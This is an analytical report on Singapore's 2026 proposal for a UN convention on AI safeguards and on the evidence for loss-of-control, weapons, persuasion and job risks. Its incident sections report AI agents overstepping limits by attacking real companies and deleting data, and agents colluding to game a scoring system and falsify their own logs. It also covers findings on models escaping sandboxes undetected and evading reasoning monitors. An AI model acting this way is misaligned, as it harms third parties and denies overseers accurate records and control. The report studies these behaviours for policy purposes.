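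A good chair can find compromises and decide which issue delegates tackle first. But if the United States continued to reject international control of AI, even a chair as skilled as Koh could probably deliver only a treaty without it.

### Light rules at home, a treaty abroad

Singapore relies heavily on voluntary safeguards, which is in tension with asking other governments to accept binding ones. Teo came closest to addressing this in February 2026. She accepted that safety research must eventually lead to standards, regulations and laws, but warned that badly targeted rules could slow innovation and give citizens a false promise of protection. She said users cannot be expected to test AI for themselves, any more than IKEA's customers test its sofas, so policymakers have to decide which duties to make mandatory and which to leave to industry or to incentives such as insurance.

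This is a reasonable defence of moving slowly on ordinary uses of AI, where regulators can learn from small failures, but it works less well for failures that could be catastrophic the first time. Teo herself said in July that the risks of AI agents were "not completely well understood", according to Young's *Risks of autonomous AI agents not yet fully understood* (2026). She had advised Southeast Asian governments to begin with dangers they already faced, such as abusive images and cyberattacks, because a more theoretical conversation might lose their interest.

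Balakrishnan offered a different answer in September, when he told the General Assembly that rules "do not stop us or slow us down", as Garekar reported. If he is right, the same reasoning supports firmer law in Singapore. Yet the government's approach at home changed little afterwards. In November Jasmin Lau, a senior minister of state, told Parliament that the government would work with industry and build on emerging standards before deciding whether it needed something like a national registry of AI agents, according to AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026).

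The two policies are easier to reconcile because they mostly affect different companies. Singapore's guidance is mostly for companies that use AI, while a treaty on safeguards would matter most for the few that build frontier models, nearly all of them abroad. American or Chinese officials could fairly object that Singapore would bear little of the burden. If a treaty required member countries to make developers test their models, Singapore would probably have to turn some of its guidance into law.

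Singapore was meanwhile promoting common technical standards, which fall between guidance and a treaty. In April 2026 IMDA and Enterprise Singapore, a trade agency, proposed an international standard for testing generative AI, according to AsiaOne's *Josephine Teo moots AI safety regulation* (2026).

On 17 September, as leading AI executives were calling for a slowdown, Teo again compared AI to aviation in a LinkedIn post. Thousands of standards and regulations keep passengers safe, she wrote, and "in time to come, we will need similar set-ups for AI". She gave no date, and said the safeguards still needed research and testing. But the comparison implies more than voluntary guidance, because civil aviation is governed by a treaty, the Chicago Convention of 1944. The treaty created the UN's aviation agency, and governments enforce the agency's safety standards through their own laws. On 25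 September, at the Asia Society in New York, Balakrishnan asked whether AI needed a convention too.

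## What Balakrishnan proposed in New York, 21 to 26 September 2026

Four days before Balakrishnan asked that question, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, had joined a statement by world leaders on frontier AI. The statement called for outside testing of the most capable models and raised the possibility of a new international institution, and Balakrishnan added the idea of a treaty.

### 21 September: the Call for Control

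Norway and Finland launched the statement on 21 September, as leaders gathered for the General Assembly. In the one-page text, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), the leaders wrote that AI could improve lives and strengthen economies, but that capable systems had recently got around testing safeguards and entered real-world systems without permission. They named no company, but two incidents that Lee (2026) mentions in *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting* fit the description. One OpenAI agent broke out of a test environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, an AI platform, and another got into the Australian government's Medicare statistics portal.

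The leaders wanted companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", and to give qualified evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They asked governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure every region has access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. They asked UN members to build on existing bodies and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, "enable verification" and bring states together when capability thresholds are crossed. Crossing a threshold presumably means that a model has become able to do something dangerous enough to need a joint response.

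"Mandatory" is the strongest word in the text, but the demand is addressed to companies. A company can insist on testing its own models, but only a government can make its rivals do the same, and the leaders did not promise to pass any laws. They may have left this vague so that governments with very different legal systems could all sign. They still asked for more than companies had promised in Seoul in 2024, since independent evaluators with real access could check the risk thresholds that developers set for themselves.

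Some press accounts made the third demand sound much firmer than it was. Garekar wrote that the leaders had called for "binding international government oversight" of frontier models, but the text does not contain the words "binding", "treaty" or "convention". The leaders asked states to explore creating an institution, which does not commit anyone to creating one. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, more accurately described the new body as a possibility, but said its job would be to supervise frontier models. The phrase "enable verification" could mean much less, such as supplying the methods governments would use to check on one another. Nothing in the text would let the institution stop a company from releasing a model.

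Twenty-two leaders signed at the launch on behalf of 20 countries and the European Commission, with both the president and prime minister signing for Finland. Twelve of the countries are European if Türkiye is counted, including Germany, Spain and the Netherlands. The other eight are Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. Singapore was the only signatory from Southeast Asia, and no Latin American leader signed. Membership in China's new AI organisation in Shanghai did not prevent South Africa from signing.

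The statement stayed open for other leaders to endorse. Stanciuc counted 21 countries on 22 September, when the Dutch government published the statement, and reporters in Singapore soon reported more than 20. Either a late signature or a double count of Finland would explain the higher figure.

Stanciuc noted that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed. The United States and China matter most, because their institutions produced nearly nine in ten of the notable AI models of 2025. Ursula von der Leyen signed as president of the European Commission, the European Union's executive, but not on behalf of the French government. Not signing did not always mean opposition, since Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that same week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during his country's coming presidency of the G20, a group of major economies.

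### 22 to 24 September: Wong, Trump and Tan

On 22 September, Wong explained on social media why he had signed the statement. AI "must always remain under human control and oversight", he wrote, according to AsiaOne's *AI holds huge promise, but humans must stay in control* (2026). He argued that effective safeguards require international cooperation because the risks cross borders, and that governments should look for practical ways to "build common ground and bring more countries along". This gradual approach suited a statement that was still gathering signatures.

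On the same day, US President Donald Trump told the General Assembly that warnings about AI safety were a hoax and likened them to warnings about climate change. He said the United States was well ahead of China and that he would not "stifle growth of something that will be bigger than the Industrial Revolution", AsiaOne reported. Twenty countries had asked for oversight of AI the day before. Trump rejected the reason for having any oversight, which is harder to negotiate over than a disagreement about its form.

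Tan Kiat How, a senior minister of state in Singapore's digital ministry, gave the most detailed account that week of what governments might agree on. He spoke on 24 September at a forum in Singapore organised by Business China, a non-profit group that promotes ties between Singapore and China. Lee reported him as saying that governments needed enough common ground on a few practical matters "so that competition does not become recklessness", but did not all need to regulate AI in the same way.

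Tan wanted governments to start with credible ways to measure what models can do, and more consistency in what they measure. He was most concerned about models' ability to help with advanced cyber operations or biological research, and to act on their own. He also wanted governments to agree on when extra safeguards take effect, particularly once tests show that a system has crossed an important threshold. His examples of safeguards included restricting access to dangerous capabilities, limiting the tools a model can reach, logging what it does, testing attempts to get around the safeguards, and making sure operators can step in. He called for countries to report serious failures to one another and to keep channels of communication open "even when competition is intense".

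Most of this matches the Call for Control, but Tan did not tie it to any legal form. Governments could write such arrangements into a treaty, or agree on them through technical standards or an exchange of letters. One of his examples needs no treaty. Singapore's central bank is working with the payment firms Ant International, Mastercard and Visa on common ways to identify AI agents that make purchases, so that an agent trusted on one network can be recognised on another. Those firms have a commercial reason to cooperate. It is less clear that a frontier developer would gain from telling foreign governments about its failures, so incident reporting is a stronger candidate for a binding rule.

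### 25 September: a question at the Asia Society

Balakrishnan was in New York from 22 to 28 September, according to AsiaOne's *Vivian Balakrishnan to make 7-day New York visit for UN General Assembly* (2026). On 25 September he spoke for about an hour with Kevin Rudd, the former Australian prime minister who now heads the Asia Society. Much of the conversation was about the rivalry between the United States and China.

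Balakrishnan named three risks from AI: people could lose control of AI agents, rogue actors could use the technology to develop biological or chemical weapons, and convincing fake images and videos could weaken public trust and harm political debate. According to IANS, he said he was no "doomsdayer" but thought the risks were "very high".

Balakrishnan told Rudd that anyone who claims "absolute control of the kill switch is fooling you", and he included the people who build the systems. A kill switch shuts a system down at once. His claim was that developers cannot guarantee such control, and the Scientific Panel had reached much the same view in July. It does not mean that every attempt to shut down an AI system would fail.

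Balakrishnan then asked, "Do we need a UN convention on AI?" He said the UN was a forum in which countries of different sizes and technological abilities could take part, and pointed to the treaties on climate change and the law of the sea as agreements that had been hard to negotiate but were needed. Both are good examples of what the UN can produce, but the United States' record on them is discouraging. It never joined the law of the sea convention, and in January 2026 the Trump administration announced that the country would leave the climate convention.

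Balakrishnan did not want to stop AI development, and said that he was not a believer in "just putting the brakes on AI". He compared developing AI to driving a fast car, which needs a powerful engine but also brakes, seat belts and rules of the road. The two remarks are compatible if he thinks of brakes as equipment that makes it safe to drive fast. But the comparison makes the problem look closer to a solution than he believes it is, because a carmaker can show that its brakes work before it sells the car, and he had just said that no AI developer can do the same for a kill switch.

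His opposition to a halt also fits the region's economic interests. He said Southeast Asia was unlikely to compete in building frontier models but could excel at using AI in public services and other fields. For that it needs access to the technology and open supply chains. A country in this position wants foreign developers to keep producing better models and to make them safer, and rules that cut off its supply would hurt it.

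### 26 September: the national statement

The next day Balakrishnan delivered Singapore's statement in the General Assembly's general debate, where each government sets out its views. He spent most of the 20-minute speech defending multilateralism, meaning cooperation among many states under shared rules. He warned that raw power increasingly decided relations between countries, and argued that this would eventually hurt strong states as well as weak ones, because force alone cannot secure supply chains or protect people from pandemics. He cited the UN aviation agency's common standards, which let 100,000 flights operate safely every day, as evidence that shared rules still work, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore makes case for multilateralism at UN General Assembly* (2026).

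Balakrishnan gave three priorities for the system: obeying international law, reforming existing institutions where necessary, and writing new rules for new technologies. He placed AI under the third and called it the "most urgent frontier". He said states "must explore all options", including "the idea of a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards". The table shows his full position on AI, drawn mainly from Garekar's report. Quoted words are Balakrishnan's.

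| Subject | What he said |
|---|---|
| Common rules | "we also need rules of the road", which people everywhere would understand alike |
| Testing | Rigorous testing and evaluation before deployment |
| Limits | "We need clear limits on what autonomous systems can do" |
| Intervention | Means to step in when systems misbehave |
| Human control | People must ultimately remain in charge, including of nuclear weapons |
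| Institution | "We may also need an international institution" to set technical standards |
| Treaty | "explore all options, including the idea of" a framework convention |
| Participation | Every state should have a meaningful stake |
| Halt to development | "It is too late to call for a halt" |

The part on testing comes closest to the Call for Control, which Balakrishnan mentioned in the speech as a sign of Singapore's contribution. It leaves negotiators two large questions: whether a company may test its own models or must let outsiders do it, and whether "deployment" includes a company's internal use of a new model. If it does not, the model could do a good deal of work, and some harm, before any test was required.

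The limits complement the means of intervention because they could reduce the damage when an attempt to intervene fails. Someone who doubts that any kill switch is certain to work therefore has good reason to restrict beforehand what a system can reach. Tan had given examples of such restrictions two days earlier, including limiting a model's tools. But these restrictions also make an agent less useful, so competing developers would be tempted to loosen them unless their rivals faced the same limits. That is probably the best argument for setting these limits by international agreement instead of leaving each country to set its own.

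Balakrishnan asked the Assembly whether people would want the nuclear button in the hands of a human being or an AI. He had made the same argument at more length to the Security Council a year earlier. The question leaves open whether the convention should cover nuclear command. If it did, it would go well beyond the non-military remit of the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, and it would need the support of nuclear-armed states. Including it would address what Balakrishnan has worried about longest, but could make the rest of the treaty harder to agree.

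Balakrishnan compared the possible institution to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which oversees the peaceful use of nuclear technology. The IAEA also carries out inspections, but he spoke of the two bodies' role in "setting common technical standards", and said an AI institution might perform some of their functions. The Call for Control went further on this point, also asking for verification and a way to convene governments in an emergency.

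Balakrishnan's reason for opposing a halt shifted a little overnight. He told Rudd that he did not believe in one. At the Assembly he said that the "genie is already out of the bottle", and that it was too late because of rivalry between the superpowers and the money at stake for companies with frontier models. This second argument, about feasibility, also applies to his own proposal, because the same rivalry and money give governments and companies reasons to resist limits on autonomous systems. Safeguards would restrict them less than a halt and so may be easier to accept, but he still has to show that they would accept safeguards despite these pressures.

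The third risk also changed, from mainly fake images and the loss of trust at the Asia Society to "pervasive political and socio-economic disruption" in Garekar's summary of the national statement. The new wording is broad enough to include lost jobs. Balakrishnan had also discussed jobs with Rudd, but as a matter of education and training, which governments mostly handle at home. A treaty on safeguards could reasonably deal with loss of control and weapons, but international rules against economic disruption in general would be much harder to write, and negotiators who tried might never finish.

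The rest of the speech suggests how he might see a treaty developing. He said that bilateral and regional agreements can complement global rules but cannot replace them. Where wider agreement is not yet possible, smaller groups can go ahead, add members over time and eventually bring their arrangements into the global system, AsiaOne reported. He was speaking about trade, and cited two Asia-Pacific trade agreements to which Singapore belongs. The approach could also suit AI, with the signatories of the Call for Control as a possible first group. But a trade agreement benefits its members even when large economies stay out, whereas testing rules would do little for safety if most frontier developers were in countries that had not accepted them.

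### How firm the proposal was

Balakrishnan used weaker wording for more formal commitments. He said that the world needs common rules and clear limits, may need an institution, and should explore a convention among other options. Someone who prefers a voluntary code could agree with all of this.

Several news organisations did not keep this distinction. The Straits Times, which published Garekar's article, used the headline "Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety". CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards* (2026) used the same verb, although "framework" without "convention" need not mean a treaty. IANS wrote in its headline that Singapore was urging a convention, and in its opening sentence that Singapore was calling for talks on one, but the remark it quoted from the Asia Society was a question. Zaidi's (2026) headline, *Singapore calls for common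 international rules and safeguards on AI*, was the closest to what Balakrishnan had said, because he asked most firmly for common rules.

"Proposes" is misleading in a UN setting, where a government that proposes a treaty normally gives other states something to decide on. Balakrishnan's sentence on the convention contains no request for a committee, a resolution or a date. The word is defensible in everyday English, since he did put the idea forward. Both of the conventions he mentioned to Rudd go back partly to requests by Malta, a much smaller country than Singapore. In 1967 Malta asked the General Assembly to put the seabed on its agenda. Its ambassador, Arvid Pardo, made the case in a speech that November, and the Assembly set up a committee in December. In 1988 Malta asked for a debate on the climate, and the Assembly passed its first resolution on the subject before the end of the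 year.

Balakrishnan said only that a UN convention on AI was worth considering. "Urges" and "calls for talks" go further than "proposes", because they imply that Singapore had decided it wanted a convention and was pressing others to start work on one. Balakrishnan also could not claim that the Call for Control's other signatories supported a convention, because they had agreed to explore an institution, not a treaty.

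Changing "AI Safeguards" to "AI safety" is a smaller error, but it also affects the meaning. AI safety is a whole field, including research into why models behave as they do, while safeguards are specific protective measures such as tests, limits and means of intervention. In nuclear diplomacy, "safeguards" refers more narrowly to the inspections and record-keeping the IAEA uses to check that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. Balakrishnan mentioned the IAEA in the same speech, so some diplomats may have thought of this meaning. But he more likely meant the ordinary one, because he used the word mainly for testing before deployment and limits on what systems may do.

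There are also reasons to take the idea seriously. A national statement to the General Assembly commits a minister to more than a question in an hour-long conversation does, because it presents the government's position, and ministries usually prepare these speeches with care. "Framework convention" is a legal term for a particular kind of treaty, and this one had already been given a name. Balakrishnan had asked the Assembly for a dialogue in 2023, common digital rules in 2024 and guardrails in 2025. In 2026 he went further than before by naming a treaty as one way to get them.

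Singapore was probably cautious on purpose. A draft resolution would have forced governments to take sides within weeks, and after Trump's speech the American answer was fairly predictable. By mentioning the idea as one option among several, Singapore could find out who was interested without risking a defeat, but it also gave other governments no reason to respond.

### Other leaders that week

Türkiye's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, made a similar call in his address to the Assembly, stressing the need for a common international legal framework for AI, according to Garekar. His wording was firmer than Balakrishnan's because he presented a legal framework as a need rather than an option. It was also vaguer, since such a framework could be one UN treaty, several regional ones or national laws that follow a common model. Türkiye's foreign minister had signed the Call for Control, so at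 least two of its 20 countries were prepared to discuss international law as well as a new institution.

By the UN's count, 135 leaders raised AI in their speeches. The count doesn't show how many supported a treaty, because a leader could raise AI to dismiss its risks, as Trump did.

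## How strong the evidence is for the three risks he named

The evidence for Balakrishnan's warnings is strongest on loss of control, because AI agents had broken into real organisations' systems before he spoke. It is weaker on weapons. On politics and jobs, researchers have measured clear effects in experiments, but it is much less certain how far those effects occur in everyday life.

### Agents that broke into real systems

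Loss of control, in the full sense, means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. No company reported in 2026 that it had permanently lost the ability to stop a model. Several reported smaller losses of control, in which their models attacked organisations that had nothing to do with the security tests being run.

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, disclosed three such incidents on 30 July 2026 after reviewing 141,006 test runs. In August it found a fourth, from January, that it had missed. The company then searched about 481 million records, of which 9.2 million showed possible signs of internet access, and found no other case as serious.

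In all four cases, Anthropic gave a model a hacking exercise against a fictional target and told it that it was in a simulation without internet access. The exercises came from an outside contractor, Irregular, and a configuration error had left the internet connection open. None of the instructions stated which systems the model was allowed to attack. As is standard in these tests, the models ran without the safeguards that normally block such work. The table summarises Anthropic's account of what happened next.

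| Model | Outcome | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 systems installed, and got into a security company's database | Kept describing its surroundings as a simulation |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company with a name similar to the fictional target's, copied user data in bulk and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real but assumed it was a permitted target |
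| Internal research model | Broke into accounts belonging to unrelated organisations | Concluded at first that it was on a copy of the internet, then stopped when it recognised the mistake |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task | Not yet analysed in the same depth |

In July, Anthropic described these as closer to operational failures, since the models had apparently mistaken real systems for simulated ones. It revised that view in September, after researchers reran the Mythos 5 case from various points with stronger hints that the systems were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model's restraint may have been luck, because it continued the attack in most of its reruns.

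Anthropic concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way, discounting evidence that should have stopped them, and had been reckless, meaning willing to do harm to complete a task. It found no attempt to conceal evidence, no coordination between models and no goal beyond the assigned exercise. Anthropic was judging its own product, but it has also given METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, wide access to investigate independently.

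Meta disclosed a similar case on 5 August. CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing* quoted Meta as blaming a misconfiguration by Irregular. The model exploited a weakness in another company's service and reportedly altered that company's internal systems, according to Claims Journal's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026). Irregular replied that the fault was the same one Anthropic had already disclosed, and that the model had not broken out of a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what a model can reach.

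Google's Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May, also in tests run by Irregular. The fictional target shared its name with a real company, according to Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026), and the model stopped once it worked out that the companies were real. Irregular says it told the developers concerned in late July, but Google did not publicly confirm the incidents until 18 September. According to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026), Google said that the model had done no damage and that the company did not regard the behaviour as misalignment, meaning a model pursuing aims or using means its developers did not intend.

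These are not three independent confirmations of the same danger, because one contractor's error exposed all three companies' models to the internet. The models also had instructions to hack something. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened in a properly isolated environment, and that such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. The error explains how the models reached real systems, but not why some carried on when there was good evidence that they had.

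Another case involved no such error. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for an exercise, and that the model took a series of unauthorised actions online.

OpenAI's incident in July was more troubling than any of these. Working together, its agents found their own way onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had unintentionally given many of the agents impossible tasks. They were looking for a way to fool the automated system that scored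 their work, and hoped to find clues about that system at Hugging Face.

The agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they joined because it would help the group. Some also tried to falsify records of their actions. The investigators found successful falsification in about 7% of the records they evaluated. All of it was small in scale and, as far as they could tell, aimed at the scoring system rather than at people. Anthropic's finding of no concealment in its own four cases therefore cannot be extended to the industry.

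Two of the three investigators came from METR and the third from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They worked at OpenAI for six days in total, without payment, and read the agents' records directly. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI published its own findings on the same day as the investigators' report. The outside report is better evidence than a company's statement alone, although OpenAI could remove non-public information from it. The investigators said they had noted any removals that were important to their conclusions.

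METR had already documented 44 incidents in a May 2026 report, using information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, The Decoder reported. In each, an agent working inside one of the companies had deliberately acted against its user's intentions, for example by inventing results or hiding what it had done. The count shows that such behaviour happens at several companies, but not how often, because it doesn't include the number of tasks that agents completed without incident.

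### Whether anyone would notice

People can correct an AI agent only if they find out what it is doing. Developers commonly use one AI model to monitor another. The monitor reads the agent's actions, or the reasoning text the agent writes while it works, and can block a step or alert a person. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) reports that the limits of many such techniques are poorly understood.

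AISI warned in May that oversight could become harder, in *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues), a report that drew on interviews with 25 experts. In December it followed up with test results in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026). It found that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than it had expected.

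One of these is the need to write things down. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news summary of the results, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without any written working. Earlier models could manage at most about six minutes' worth. A monitor that relies on written reasoning has little to check if a model can do that much without it. Recent models are also better at leaving particular content out of their reasoning when researchers ask them to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

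AISI also told models to try to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped undetected in 45% of the attempts it made, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. But Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of its runs. If it refused equally often in every sandbox, it escaped undetected in about 16% of all its runs in the weakest one. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions, and AISI still considers monitoring useful.

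Anthropic's results for Mythos 5.2 look much more reassuring. Help Net Security reported in November 2026 that, in a deliberately weakened sandbox, the model used files or login details from outside in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. The two sets of results are compatible because AISI seems to have tested how well a model can escape when told to, and Anthropic how often it oversteps its limits without being told to. Together they suggest that Mythos 5.2 is less likely than Mythos 5 to break out unprompted but would be harder to catch than earlier models if it tried.

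The 3.1% may be unreliable. In one pre-release test, AISI found that Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it might be under evaluation, and good behaviour under those conditions may not carry over to real work. Anthropic has had the same difficulty in trying to recreate the Mythos 5 incident. Its newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took a severely harmful action in roughly 30% of simulated runs, against roughly 80% for Mythos 5. But the newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so nobody can be sure what they would have done on the real internet.

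Monitors can also be misled without any intent to deceive. When Anthropic tried new monitors on the records of its incidents, the ones that read a model's reasoning missed the Mythos 5 case because the model insisted that it was in a simulation and the monitors reached the same conclusion. Other monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught this type of behaviour. The AISI results support Verma's argument in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (2026) that companies moved quickly to lock down their systems after the summer's incidents, but that their ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what models can do.

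### What a kill switch can and cannot do

Whether Balakrishnan was right that nobody has absolute control of the kill switch depends largely on where the model runs.

Most of the strongest models run only on computers that their developers own or rent. Users send requests over the internet and never hold a copy of the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Developers therefore have a kill switch for these models, because they can stop an agent, cut off a customer or withdraw the model from everyone. Nothing in the published accounts of the 2026 incidents suggests that a model resisted being switched off.

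Being able to switch off a model still falls short of absolute control. Somebody has to know there is a reason to do it, and Anthropic learned of its January incident seven months later. The OpenAI agents exchanged messages for about five days. Switching off a model also cannot undo what it has already done. Stopping Mythos 5 would not have removed its malicious package from the 15 systems that had installed it. As more businesses and public services come to depend on a model, shutting it down for everyone becomes more disruptive, and executives may put it off. If someone stole a copy of the weights, the developer would have no control over that copy.

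The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download. Each person who runs a copy can turn off their own, but no single party can recall them all. The developer can take down its download page, websites can remove the files, and cloud companies can refuse to host a particular user, but none of this affects a copy on a private machine. Users can also remove many of the built-in safeguards or retrain the model for another purpose.

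Few people can run thousands of agents from these copies at home, because the largest models need expensive chips. Open-weight models have also generally been some months behind the best closed ones, but a capability that exists today on a company's servers may be available to download next year.

Testing before release matters more for open-weight models than for any other kind, because the developer can't withdraw them once they are released. In 2026, however, the Trump administration told developers that its voluntary safety tests would not cover open-weight models, according to Claims Journal.

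Balakrishnan's remark is therefore correct as he worded it, and nearly beyond dispute for open weights.

UN experts have warned against "apocalyptic" rhetoric about AI, and the evidence so far gives their warning some support. The agents did limited damage, the companies could still stop them, and most of the cases began with a badly built test. One counterargument is that past damage is a poor guide to a technology that changes this fast. Models that could do far more harm are likely to follow, and AISI sees no sign that the decline in monitoring will reverse by itself. Balakrishnan took the risks seriously without predicting catastrophe.

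### Biological and chemical weapons

Nobody can ethically test whether AI would help rogue actors to develop such weapons, so researchers have to look at parts of the problem.

Models do well on written tests. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes the institute's work on more than 30 frontier systems, which covers chemistry and biology as well as hacking. According to a summary by the trade association techUK, the institute found that models' knowledge of chemistry and biology had gone well beyond PhD level, and that agents with the right tools were becoming more useful for designing biological materials.

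The best evidence on the gap between knowing how to do laboratory work and being able to do it comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers randomly assigned 153 people in the Boston area with little or no laboratory experience to work with either the internet alone or the internet and the leading AI models. Over eight weeks, participants worked without a teacher in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Their five tasks together resembled the steps for producing a virus, and the virus they used was harmless. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

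The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. In the AI group, 4 of 77 did (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 in the internet group (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant, so AI gave these novices no detectable advantage, even though the researchers used versions of the models without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

The other results were a little less comforting. The AI group succeeded more often on four of the five tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. People with AI also tended to get further in tasks they did not finish. When the researchers pooled all the tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from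 0.74 times (a handicap) to 2.62 times (a large benefit).

The range is wide because so few people succeeded. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of completing the core tasks. The trial makes a very large benefit to novices unlikely, but it could easily have missed a moderate one.

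Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. That fits the idea that people learn manual skills better by watching than by reading. The AI users also lost confidence in the models over the eight weeks, and those who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Models often gave wrong answers on one of the core tasks, and novices may not have known enough to spot the errors. A trained biologist probably would spot them, so the result is weak evidence of how much AI could help a skilled person with bad intentions.

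The trial may be even weaker evidence about current models. It ran from June to August 2025, mostly with Anthropic's Claude 4 models, Google's Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4 series. These models were more than a year old when Balakrishnan spoke. Hong and colleagues advise against treating their findings as a worst case. But the trial also left out some of the hardest parts of a real attempt. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants did not have to combine the separate tasks into one project or avoid the police.

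The developers' ratings give more cause for concern than the trial does. In July 2025, OpenAI began treating some of its models as "High" capability in biology as a precaution, because it could not rule out that they would help novices cause serious harm. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treats the model as having reached the company's threshold for help with known chemical or biological weapons. In November, Anthropic judged that the newer Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher threshold for novel weapons. These ratings trigger extra safeguards, and companies set them cautiously, so reaching a threshold does not prove that a model could enable someone to obtain a weapon.

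Those safeguards help, but British government testers found ways around them in every system they examined, although finding a general method took minutes with one generation of models and several hours with the next. Evidence on chemical weapons is even thinner, because the Hong trial dealt only with biology. Balakrishnan's claim is plausible, and the possible harm is large enough to justify precautions, but nobody has yet shown in a laboratory that AI can guide a novice through every step of making a biological or chemical weapon.

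### Fake images and political persuasion

The third risk, which Balakrishnan widened overnight from fake images to political and economic disruption, is the broadest. His original concern was fake images, which people are bad at spotting. Roca and colleagues at Microsoft, in *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?* (2025), analysed about 287,000 judgements by more than 12,500 people who had played an online quiz. The players correctly told real images from AI-generated ones 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They had chosen to take part and were looking for fakes, so people scrolling through a news feed may well do worse. Image generators have also improved since the study.

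Loss of trust in public life is harder to measure than whether people are fooled by a picture. One worry is that politicians will dismiss genuine evidence as fake. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested whether this helps them in *The Liar's Dividend* (2025), with five experiments on more than 15,000 American adults. Politicians who called a true scandal misinformation won back some support when people had read about the scandal, but not when they had seen a video of it. The researchers collected their data before realistic AI video was widely available, so video may be easier to dismiss now.

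Research on persuasion by chatbots is stronger. Hackenburg and colleagues, in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), ran three experiments with 76,977 people in Britain, 19 AI models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, before and after a short conversation with a model. The version the researchers had optimised most heavily for persuasion moved opinions by about 16 points on average. It worked mainly by filling its answers with factual claims, about 30% of which were inaccurate. Tailoring the argument to the individual added little. A month after conversations with one of the models, more than a third of the effect remained.

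Changing someone's vote is harder than changing their view on a single policy. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin and colleagues had about 2,300 Americans talk to a model that argued for one of the two main candidates before the 2024 presidential election. The pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Donald Trump. These shifts are small, but larger than researchers usually find for political advertisements. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, the shift was about 10 points.

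These are large, randomised studies, and their results broadly agree. Their main limitation is that the researchers paid people to take part in a political conversation. Campaigns would have to get voters to do so voluntarily, and opponents could use the same tools to respond. The experiments show that AI can change political opinions at low cost, but they cannot establish that it has swung an election or weakened trust in a whole society.

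### Jobs

Economic disruption is easier to measure, at least in the United States. Fortune reported in December that Goldman Sachs had counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, or about 0.3% of the roughly 1.7 million people American employers lay off or dismiss in a typical month.

Relying on those explanations can make the count too high or too low. An executive may prefer to credit AI for cuts caused by weak sales or earlier over-hiring. A company that stops recruiting because AI does the work has laid nobody off, so it does not appear in the count.

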